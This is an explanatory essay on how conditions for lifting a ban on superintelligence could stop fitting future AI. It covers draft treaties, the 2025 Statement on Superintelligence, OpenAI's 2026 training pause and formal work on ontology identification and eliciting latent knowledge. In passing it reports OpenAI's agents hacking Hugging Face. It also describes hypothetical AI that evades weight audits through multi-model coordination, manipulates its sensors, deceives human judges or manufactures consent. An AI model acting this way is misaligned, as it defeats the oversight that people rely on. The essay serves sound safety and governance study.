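# Conditions for lifting an AI ban when future concepts are unknown

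## Conditions for lifting an AI ban, and how their terms can stop fitting

A ban on advanced AI is a law or treaty that forbids building AI systems beyond some level of power. The usual target is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking. Supporters fear that such a system would pursue aims its makers never intended, and that nobody could stop it once it existed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training and restrict research. In late November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence, while President Trump opposed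 anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

Few people who propose an AI ban want it to last forever. Someone therefore has to decide at the start what the conditions for lifting it will be, and write them down before anyone has seen the AI systems and safety checks they will have to cover.

### A ban that an AI enforces

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, enforcement falls to inspectors, intelligence agencies and, in the last resort, governments. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), instead describes enforcement by an AI system somewhat more intelligent than humans. This "AI Nanny" would have access to worldwide surveillance, control of a large force of robots, and a fixed set of goals that includes preventing technologies that would threaten its work. Goertzel's reason was that regulators move slowly, while technology lets ever smaller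 groups do ever greater damage with less money and skill.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes more explicitly how to build any institution of this kind. Its founders write a constitution and train an AI to understand the text and have the goal of enforcing it. They give that AI the power to enforce it and store copies in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. From time to time, someone reloads the original copy, which checks that the working systems have not drifted from their original goals as they learned. Forethought argues that such an arrangement could run indefinitely, though nobody has built one. In what follows, an *enforcing AI* is an AI system with the job of upholding a ban and judging whether the conditions for ending it hold.

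Part of Goertzel's basic argument is that a permanent or very long limit on new technology is undesirable. He chose the word "nanny" for his proposed system because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The system would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is arbitrary. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and create powers that a government could abuse, and they intend it to last only while AI development remains catastrophically dangerous.

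Such a delay might last until a fixed time, until fixed conditions hold, or permanently, according to *Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI and rationality. A fixed date is easy to apply, but the danger may not have passed by then. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially and still be too short, because experts disagree widely about how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. This makes it appealing to use an *unlock condition*, a written condition that must hold before anyone relaxes or lifts the ban.

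An unlock condition can fail in two ways. A *false unlock* lifts the ban while the danger it guards against is still there, and a *false lock* keeps the ban after the danger has gone. When humans enforce the ban, a false lock is often the lesser evil because people can correct it later. That is much less clear when the enforcer is a machine that could run indefinitely and that nobody can overrule.

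The same feature is why the conditions have to be drafted early. A parliament can amend a clumsy condition, but Goertzel gives his system a strong inhibition against changing its own goals. If outsiders could edit those goals, anyone who wanted the ban gone would try to. Forethought's reloaded original serves a similar purpose. Checking against the original preserves the goal, but it also preserves what the original took the words to mean.

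Goertzel addressed this objection in his essay. Critics told him that nobody could specify the goals precisely, that the system might come to interpret them in an unintended way, and that it would then refuse correction. He called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". As a partial remedy, he proposed adding a goal to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that the system is misreading its other goals, but he granted that it might misread this goal too.

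### Ontologies and ontological shifts

An *ontology* is the set of things and categories that a person, a law or an AI uses to describe the world. The ontology of a shop that rents out films on tape includes tapes, shelves, customers and returns. Suppose the owner makes a rule that customers may take another film once the last tape is back and rewound. Then discs, which can't be rewound, replace tapes. A clerk who follows the rule to the letter must either turn every customer away or decide that a disc counts as rewound. When films begin to arrive over the internet, customers have nothing to return either. The owner's purpose, that the next customer should find a film ready to play, still makes sense, but the wording of the rule no longer fits. An *ontological shift* is a change of this kind, after which it is unclear what the terms of an older rule refer to.

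The same problem can arise with an artificial agent's goal, which may refer to entities in the agent's model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it is unclear how the agent should score any state of the world. De Blanc proposes a *translation*, a mapping that restates the old goal in the terms of the new model, and later formal work studies the limits of such mappings.

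A change of name alone is a smaller problem, though not always a harmless one. VOA now writes "SI" for what it explains is "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI", and a treaty that uses the older word would need only a note that the two terms mean the same thing. The problem is greater for a treaty against superintelligence. Read literally, a ban drafted in 2025 would forbid spam filters if the word came to cover all AI, as it seems to when President Trump calls the United States "the world leader in superintelligence".

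Most human rules have survived revolutions in physics. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that this is because people value things that appear only in high-level descriptions of the world, so a discovery about atoms doesn't change those values. They add in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens when the high-level descriptions themselves change. Rules about AI are vulnerable to this kind of change because their terms come from engineering practice, which changes with further research.

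### An invented clause

To see how this could go wrong in a ban, it helps to have a specific text. The following clause is invented, though a real draft could easily contain something like it:

> Training runs above 10^24 FLOP stay banned until an accredited audit can identify the goals encoded in a trained model's weights.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step in a computer, and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of a computation. A training run is the long computation that adjusts an AI model by trial and correction on large amounts of data until it performs well. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Interpretability is the study of a model's weights to try to work out what the model is doing and why.

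Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). This limit is below the estimates they cite for some well-known models of 2025, about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Drafters like this measure partly because the total computation used in training is a key determinant of what a model can do, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Outsiders can also hope to check it, because training on this scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. FLOP is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in a rule in place of what the rule is really about, here the danger of the resulting system.

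The second half of the clause addresses the reason for the ban. Scher and colleagues write that researchers can sometimes find features in the weights associated with particular inputs or outputs, but that the deeper mechanisms remain opaque and no one can say with certainty why a model made a given choice. An audit that could reveal a model's goals would remove much of that worry. The clause is quite sensible as a condition written with today's AI in mind.

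### Three future systems

**System X learns continuously.** It adjusts its weights with every conversation and task for as long as it is switched on, whereas today's developers freeze a model's weights after training and then release it.

Whether anyone has carried out a training run above the limit depends on how runs are counted. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly, as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by a learning method. On that definition, System X is in one endless run. Suppose it works on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that their draft would leave unmonitored. At full speed those chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so System X would cross 10^24 after roughly two years and become illegal without having done anything new. An enforcer could also count each day's learning as a separate run of about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP,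 and then System X would stay legal forever. Nothing in the clause favours either count.

The audit condition has the same problem. Auditors who spend a month examining a copy of the weights learn what System X's goals were a month ago. Whether that satisfies the condition depends on how much System X has changed since then. The drafters assumed that a trained model would not change, so they gave no instruction on this point, and the clause has no clear application.

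**System Y** consists of 5,000 small models, each trained with 10^21 FLOP. Their total training compute is five times the limit, but no single run comes near it. Accredited auditors examine the models one by one and correctly identify the goals in each set of weights. One model schedules deliveries, another answers letters, and none has an alarming goal. An audit can now do what the clause requires, so the enforcing AI lifts the ban.

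Together, however, the models plan. They pass messages and build on one another's work, and over weeks the group pursues an aim that no single model has. That aim exists only in the exchange between the models, so an audit of their weights won't find it. This is a false unlock, and in one respect it is worse than the confusion over System X, which is at least obvious. With System Y, every word in the clause still seems to apply, and the auditors are honest and competent. The drafters' test was reasonable as long as the thing with the weights was also the thing with the goals. In System Y the individual models have the weights and the group has the goal, so a concept has shifted, and the drafters did not merely pick a poor test.

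System Z is a hypothetical program with no trained weights. An automated search assembles it from readable parts, using 10^25 operations. Its builders then prove mathematically that it cannot act outside certain bounds. This example assumes that the proof is sound and the bounds are the right ones.

An enforcing AI that treats the search as a kind of training will count it as a run above the limit. The run stays banned until an audit can identify goals in the weights, but System Z has no weights. The evidence of its safety may be better than any audit could supply, but it does not satisfy this clause, so the result is a false lock. The lock could become permanent if most researchers moved to building systems like Z, because work on reading weights would stop and the required audit would never exist.

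An enforcing AI could instead decide that a search for a program is not a training run, and so allow System Z. That decision would be right only by luck, since the AI would also allow a dangerous system built the same way.

### Outdated numbers and failed concepts

Some problems with a clause like this can easily be fixed by changing a number. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a developer would need about 1/243 as much, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 to stop the same models. Progress can also come in jumps. On the estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or about two years' progress at once. Their draft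 allows its thresholds to be changed after it takes effect, which would address both kinds of progress.

Changing the number does not help with Systems X, Y and Z. A lower limit would not settle when System X's run began or ended. It would catch the small models in System Y, along with many harmless ones, but each model would still pass its audit. The problem with System Z is the word "weights", which has no number attached. A useful test is whether any other number would make the clause sort the known cases correctly. If so, the number is outdated, and if not, a concept has failed.

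One can gradually turn into the other. Some newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and that computation isn't included in the training count. A lower training limit makes up for part of this. But the more these gains matter, the less training FLOP indicates how dangerous a model is, wherever the limit is set. Scher and colleagues see early signs of this change and warn that a new approach to AI which needed far less computation would undermine their treaty. They therefore define AI broadly, so that researchers cannot escape the ban by inventing a method its terms don't cover. They admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

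Unlike updating a number, replacing a failed concept also involves choices about what people want. LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, an article on how to give an AI goals that survive a change in its picture of the world, describes a machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its builders know about atoms but not what is inside them, and they define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then discovers nuclei, and with them carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old definition cannot settle whether carbon-14 counts, but any new definition will, even if its author never considered the question. Someone who replaces "weights" in the clause with "whatever stores the system's goals" has likewise taken a position on whether System Y's messages belong in the audit.

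The article points out that the natural response, having the machine ask its makers, can fail in the same way because the machine must still recognise them after its picture of the world has changed. The word "accredited" in the invented clause creates a small version of the problem, since the accrediting body may have closed, merged or handed its work to another AI by the time the audit is ready.

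This raises two questions for anyone drafting such a ban. How should an enforcing AI apply a clause whose terms no longer fit the systems it encounters? And could the drafters have written a better clause without knowing any more about the future?

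## What proposed bans and recent pauses say about how they end

The invented clause went wrong because it described how the ban would end in the technical terms of its day. Most real proposals don't do this. They contain pages of numbers and lists on what they would stop, but only a sentence or two, or nothing, on how the ban would end.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters ranging from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. They want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus"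 that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the project has strong buy-in from the public.

Neither condition mentions weights or audits, so both still work for the systems on which the invented clause failed. Scientists could assess System Z by examining its proof, and System Y by watching how its small models behave as a group.

General wording can still change as people restate it, and this wording did within months. In Hardin's own summary, the ban lasts until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public buy-in. A U.S. poll released with the statement found 64% in favour of waiting for scientific agreement that superintelligence *is* safe and controllable. In early 2026 Lord Hunt, a British peer and former minister, supported the same demand, but in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* he described it as a pause until there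 is scientific consensus that the work *can* be done safely.

These are different tests. One careful design on paper might persuade scientists that a superintelligence can be built safely, but to believe that it will be, they must also trust the companies and governments that would build it. It is hard to see how anyone could show that the technology is reliably safe before an example exists, and the ban forbids building one. Human readers overlook these differences, but an AI enforcing the ban would have to act on whichever test its makers gave it.

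The conditions also rely on concepts that could undergo an ontological shift. "Scientific consensus" now means agreement among human researchers. If AI systems came to do most of the research on AI safety, someone would have to decide whether their agreement counted, and whether the agreement of human scientists who could no longer follow the work still did. An AI that was very good at persuasion might also be able to manufacture public buy-in.

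The signatories don't agree on what would satisfy them either. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a much higher bar. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, considers superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, so perhaps no evidence of safety would change his mind. Loose wording probably helped all three to sign the same sentence, but it would cause problems later if an AI enforcing the ban tried to settle an unclear case by working out what the signatories had meant.

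### Two treaties with detailed limits

Draft treaties are longer because they have to specify what inspectors should look for. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published their draft in November 2025. It shares much of its wording with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction.

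Both define superintelligence as any AI so far beyond humans in its thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition should still work as AI methods change, because it doesn't depend on how anyone builds the AI, and a group of small models could meet it as easily as one large model. It does depend on how well humanity can defend itself, which may change. Inspectors also can't use it, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity. The parties are therefore to assume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence.

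The definition leaves out safety. Even a superintelligence with a flawless proof of good behaviour would presumably still be able to destroy humanity, so it would still be illegal, because the parties promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". The preamble suggests this might not be permanent, since the parties affirm the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions".

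The limits on training are much more specific. Both drafts cap a training run at 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in the invented clause, and forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the treaty. Developers may carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. In the version by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a supervised run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an official whitelist. Under the more lenient If Anyone Builds It treaty, developers report the run to a new international agency and may proceed if the agency hasn't replied after 30 days.

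The whitelist deals with unknown technology by forbidding any new technique at this scale until an official adds it to the list. This guards against dangerous inventions that nobody foresaw, but it will tend to err by keeping harmless ones banned.

Both drafts also restrict research, and this is where the drafters tried hardest to allow for future developments. The drafts define "methods used to create frontier models" with a long list, from the architecture of a model to the selection of its data, and state that the list is incomplete and that "new methods may be created in the future". But they exclude any method that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting (giving the model better instructions). If researchers found a way for a model to become far more capable by keeping notes and rereading them, its parameters would stay the same, so this research would seem to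 fall outside the definition. The drafters are aware of something like this gap, because their notes on testing call for officials to watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better.

A footnote in the If Anyone Builds It treaty shows how quickly such categories can date. Developers now divide a model's life into pre-training, post-training and inference, the stage when people use it. The footnote notes that AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016, doesn't fit cleanly into this scheme, which is why the treaty uses the looser phrase "development, deployment, or use".

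Restricting research could also prevent the work that would justify lifting the ban, for example if the safest design turned out to be something like System Z. The If Anyone Builds It treaty covers research into kinds of AI other than machine learning from the start, while Scher and colleagues would add such research if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Officials could sometimes avoid the problem by classing a line of research as "controlled", which allows it to continue under monitoring.

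### Who may change the words

Both texts set out how to revise their limits and definitions, and the procedures differ considerably.

| Change | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits and technical definitions | Technical body proposes; the United States or China can veto | Agency proposes; a majority of council members present and voting decides |
| Emergency change | Director-General acts alone, for 30 days | Director-General acts alone, for 30 days |
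| Exception for an activity considered safe | Technical body grants it; the United States or China can veto | Two-thirds of the council must agree |
| Amendment to the articles | Every member of the council must agree | Any country in the treaty can block it |

The Director-General heads the technical body or agency. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China and can admit others. The other treaty's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

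The emergency power applies when doing nothing would pose a security risk, so in practice it can only be used to tighten the rules. An official who discovers that a limit has begun to restrict harmless systems must go through the council to loosen it.

The If Anyone Builds It treaty can be amended only if no party objects. It cites the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as its precedent for making changes hard, but the rule it quotes from that treaty requires only a majority of the parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, another of its models, has 193 parties. If as many countries joined the AI treaty, any one of them could stop the others from formally ending the ban.

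The council could end most of the ban in practice much more easily by raising the training limits, which would leave every article in place, though the drafters may not have intended this. The council needs ten of its 15 members for a quorum, and a simple majority of those voting can change the limits. If the Director-General proposed a thousandfold increase, six votes might be enough. By contrast, a narrow exception for one medical system would need two-thirds of the council. Opponents could reply that such a large increase changes the purpose of the article, which requires an amendment. But the council also rules on disputes about the treaty, so the members who voted for the increase could help decide whether it was lawful.

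This division between technical definitions and purposes works better when a number goes out of date than when a concept fails. To deal with System X, officials would have to replace "training run" with a concept that fits an AI that never stops learning. The replacement would settle how much continuous learning the parties are willing to tolerate, even though it looks like a technical correction. The drafts don't make clear which procedure should apply, so an enforcing AI that followed them to the letter would have to choose between six votes and unanimity before it could consider the new definition.

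### The missing exit

Both treaties have "unlimited duration". A country can withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other countries may still use force against it afterwards if it seems to be working towards superintelligence. A country therefore cannot legally resume the banned work by withdrawing.

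The If Anyone Builds It treaty contains no clause on ending the ban. According to its final note, a broader treaty could include a shared vision of how AI development might eventually continue, but agreeing on one seems "an extra difficult step". The note argues that countries can agree to stop the race without agreeing on what should come after it. This is a reasonable political argument, similar to the reason the Statement could attract such different supporters. But without such a clause, the treaty creates no duty to work towards lifting the ban. Member states have "the option" of paying for research on alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people intend.

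Scher and colleagues discuss how the ban might end, but they do so in the paper that introduces their draft, not in the draft's article on duration. They write that the details "remain open to debate" and that the conditions "may include" an alignment field that has solved problems for years, a consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments might also want to require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability.

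The track record is the most concrete item here, but it could easily lead to the ban being lifted too early. Scher and colleagues themselves think that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only at advanced levels of ability, when people could not recover from a failure. Under their ban, researchers would build up their record mostly on models below the training limit, with larger ones allowed only as exceptions. The field could therefore solve every problem it met for ten years without meeting the harder ones, which matter most.

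The additional items have the opposite effect. If unemployment is on the list, a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe could stay illegal for as long as it threatened people's jobs. Whether that is a false lock depends on what the ban was for, which the drafters leave partly to governments. They clearly prefer an agreement that permits a long halt, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one would do.

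An appendix describes a possible path to the treaty and beyond it. Once the ban is in effect, the next stage is "Solving for ASI" (artificial superintelligence), followed by the safe implementation of ASI. Scher and colleagues list the problems that the world would need to solve, but add that the list "could look different when more is known about ASI development", in effect admitting that they can't yet write the condition for lifting the ban. They don't specify who would declare the problems solved, but it would probably be the council, because only the council can amend the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement goes through the articles one by one but leaves out the conditions for lifting the ban. The only result of adoption it describes is the "breathing room" the treaty would provide for research and coordination.

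The ban might also end without anyone meeting the conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who feared a covert project elsewhere might weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

The same drafts set fairly precise conditions for ending smaller measures. If a country attacks a data centre to stop a superintelligence project, it must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop without delay once, for example, inspectors verify that the owners have surrendered or destroyed the chips. The drafts are vaguer wherever ending a measure depends on safety. When monitoring reveals worrying behaviour in a training run, officials can pause the run until they consider it safe to proceed, and the drafts contain no test for this. The drafters seem to have been precise where they could picture the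 finished state, such as a destroyed chip.

### What OpenAI was waiting for

In 2026 OpenAI had to write conditions of this kind for itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as Critical. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

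OpenAI's pause was narrow. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. The company stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, all training or its products.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and the August announcement gave no end date for the hold. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's explanation that it would first train and test on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". That phrase does not specify how much evidence is needed or name an outside judge.

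The company's rule for starting a pause is far more exact. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a new monitoring system with which OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert is about a likely serious security violation, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. Engineers can easily apply that comparison while they have Sol at hand and the new model does roughly the same kind of work, but it would mean very little in a treaty applied 50 years later.

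OpenAI can use a vague condition for restarting because the people who wrote it are still there to interpret it. They can also change it whenever they like, which is a serious weakness because the company loses money by waiting and decides for itself whether the condition is met. Other developers would find it hard to rely on such a condition. Fortune reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing "across labs and across countries". A rival company or government would want to know how much evidence of alignment was enough before it agreed to stop and start on the same terms.

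### Which wording would last longer

These texts mostly support the idea that drafters define a ban in detail and its end in general terms. The Statement, however, is general about both. The two treaties ban superintelligence but define it broadly, by what it could do. Their detail is in the limits on chips, training and research, which are meant to keep people from getting close to building it.

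The drafters wanted numerical limits there to prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". They would rather limit AI by its abilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they settled for a proxy. Their argument for numbers applies equally to the end of the ban, because "due caution" and "strong" controls are also qualitative language, and the parties will interpret them differently when billions of dollars depend on the answer.

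The numbers are also tentative. Scher and colleagues want readers to treat their figures "only as guesses". The If Anyone Builds It drafters, who say they are not experts in international law, cap unmonitored clusters at 16 chips, twice the number the book called clearly safe. They expect officials to keep adjusting the cap.

The wording of the general conditions should stay meaningful for longer than a compute limit. A 10^24 FLOP limit needs regular correction as methods improve, and no correction will help if training stops being a separate event. "Safely and controllably" would still mean something in either case. But the general conditions include no way to tell whether they have been met, so under a treaty people have to decide. The council can debate the question, consult scientists, and hold a review conference every three years.

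An enforcing AI with fixed goals would change this arrangement a great deal. If it received only the numbers, it would keep applying them long after they had stopped reflecting the danger. If it received only the general words, it would decide what "safely" means, using whatever understanding it had when its makers fixed its goals. The Statement's conditions have one advantage here, because they refer to the judgement of scientists and the public. The AI would need to recognise genuine consensus and public support, which is still difficult but does not require a correct theory of safety, and people could at least dispute its reading without first solving alignment.

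## Formal results on carrying a goal into a new model of the world

An enforcing AI with fixed goals will keep learning, and its best description of AI may eventually no longer include training runs or weights. It would then need to restate its old goal in its new terms. Researchers have studied this problem mathematically, mostly in toy cases such as a robot in a corridor, a diamond in a vault, or a container of gas.

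### A robot in a corridor

The simplest worked case comes from de Blanc, whose proposal for translating goals came up earlier. He considers agents whose model of the world is a finite list of possible states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The agent never observes the state itself. Its goal is a function U that scores each state.

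In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor four cells long. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall it stays where it is. Its sensor tells it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. U is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The robot then discovers that the corridor has five cells. U is defined only on the four old cells, so strictly speaking it gives no score to anything in the new model.

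De Blanc's answer is a map, φ, from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so it can send a new state to old cell 2 with some probability and otherwise to old cell 3. The new state's score is the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities. This new goal is written U∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then U".

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the two models behave, not on how their states are named, and to be nearly one-to-one when the models are nearly identical. He therefore also looks for a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, and picks the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what a step to the right will do, and translate that prediction back, the result should match the new model's direct prediction. The sensor readings should match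 too, and both checks should also work in the opposite direction.

He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two agree, and it becomes infinite if the approximation gives no chance at all to something that does happen. In symbols, φ and φ⁻¹ minimise

> Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

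Here Tˣ is the table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, A is the table of sensor readings for each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in both sensor terms, which the sizes of the tables don't allow. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

De Blanc's program started from random maps and repeatedly made small changes that reduced the total. Different runs gave different answers, and the table shows the best of ten. The last column shows the result for a second goal, being anywhere in the right half of the corridor, which de Blanc did not consider.

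| Cell in the real corridor | Old cell that φ assigns | Score for "right end" | Score for "right half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The robot with the original goal still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also points out that the two maps nearly undo each other, so little information is lost in translation. This is less true of the middle cell. When it is translated into the old model and back, it maps to itself only 28% of the time and otherwise to one of its neighbours.

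The second goal causes more trouble, because its score in the middle cell is about a half. A robot can work with that, since it will prefer the cells that score 1. But an unlock condition can't be half met, because the ban is either in force or not. If the drafters had set the threshold at 0.5, the middle cell would fail by 0.004. The corridor is symmetric, so presumably the true value is exactly one half and the shortfall comes from the program's imperfect search.

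De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and acknowledges that it works only for finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change. He also pictures programmers specifying a family of possible models and translating the goal into each before switching the agent on. That would protect a ban only if the new model were one its drafters had included in the family.

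He considered avoiding translation by giving the agent a goal about its sensor readings, which remain the same whatever theory explains them. He rejected this because the readings are only a proxy for what people want done in the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings.

### Where is the diamond?

De Blanc could write φ as a table because he had a complete list of states for both models. A modern AI system learns its own model of the world, and nobody has a list of what is in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and others call this the ontology identification problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates it with the diamond-making machine described earlier, and distinguishes two ways the machine's builders might fail. They might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, as was the case before physicists discovered the nucleus. Or they might know what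 a diamond is but be unable to find diamonds in the machine's model.

The entry's example of the second failure is an agent with unlimited computing power whose theories of the world are programs that predict what its camera will show next. One of the most accurate programs may simulate every atom in the room in detail. But the builders don't know which part of the program represents carbon, so they can't connect a goal about diamonds to it.

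Allowing the agent only theories that describe the world as a collection of atoms would ensure that the builders' definition of diamond always applies, but Arbital describes how this fails. When such an agent sees evidence of quantum physics, it cannot conclude that atoms are made of smaller things, because none of its theories permits that. The simplest theory left is that an enormous computer, itself built of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the output to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world that contains the computer. An enforcing AI with a hard-coded notion of a training run could go wrong in the same way. It would never conclude that training runs were obsolete, and would look for hidden ones behind whatever it saw.

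A sensible agent would decide that carbon had always been "nuclei with six protons" and keep pursuing its goal. According to Arbital, nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for this step, so the entry evidently doesn't count de Blanc's method for tiny, fully listed models. It also predicts that the problem will appear long before an AI makes any discovery in physics, since an AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time. This is closer to the case of an AI ban, where the likely changes are in engineering.

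A commenter on the entry objected that the problem comes entirely from the toy example, since nobody would really define a diamond by hand. The commenter argued that a capable system would learn the meaning of "diamond" or "programmer" from experience, and would adjust it by the same process when its model of physics changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom apparently had the same reaction independently. The objection partly holds for the kind of enforcing AI that Forethought describes, which would learn its constitution by training and so would never store "training run" as a formula. But learning from past usage helps only where that usage settles how a term applies. It doesn't settle this for System X, which never stops training, and a reloaded original copy would not learn the answer later.

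### The vault and its camera

One of Arbital's suggestions is to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This requires a way to identify what caused a given picture. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the same difficulty in a more practical form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of them would leave the vault empty with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone, or it could not have predicted the video. The problem is how to get the predictor to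 tell people this.

The natural approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and to train it on easy cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

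The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers whenever the person is right, so training on easy cases cannot separate them. If the people labelling the data make even one mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. On hard cases, where a person would be fooled, only the direct translator is useful.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification. The centre's later *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the problem seems especially hard when the mismatch between the two models can be arbitrarily severe. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. *ELK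 prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state only to choose at random among the stories that would fit the video, so its answers vary a great deal but contain no information about the real diamond.

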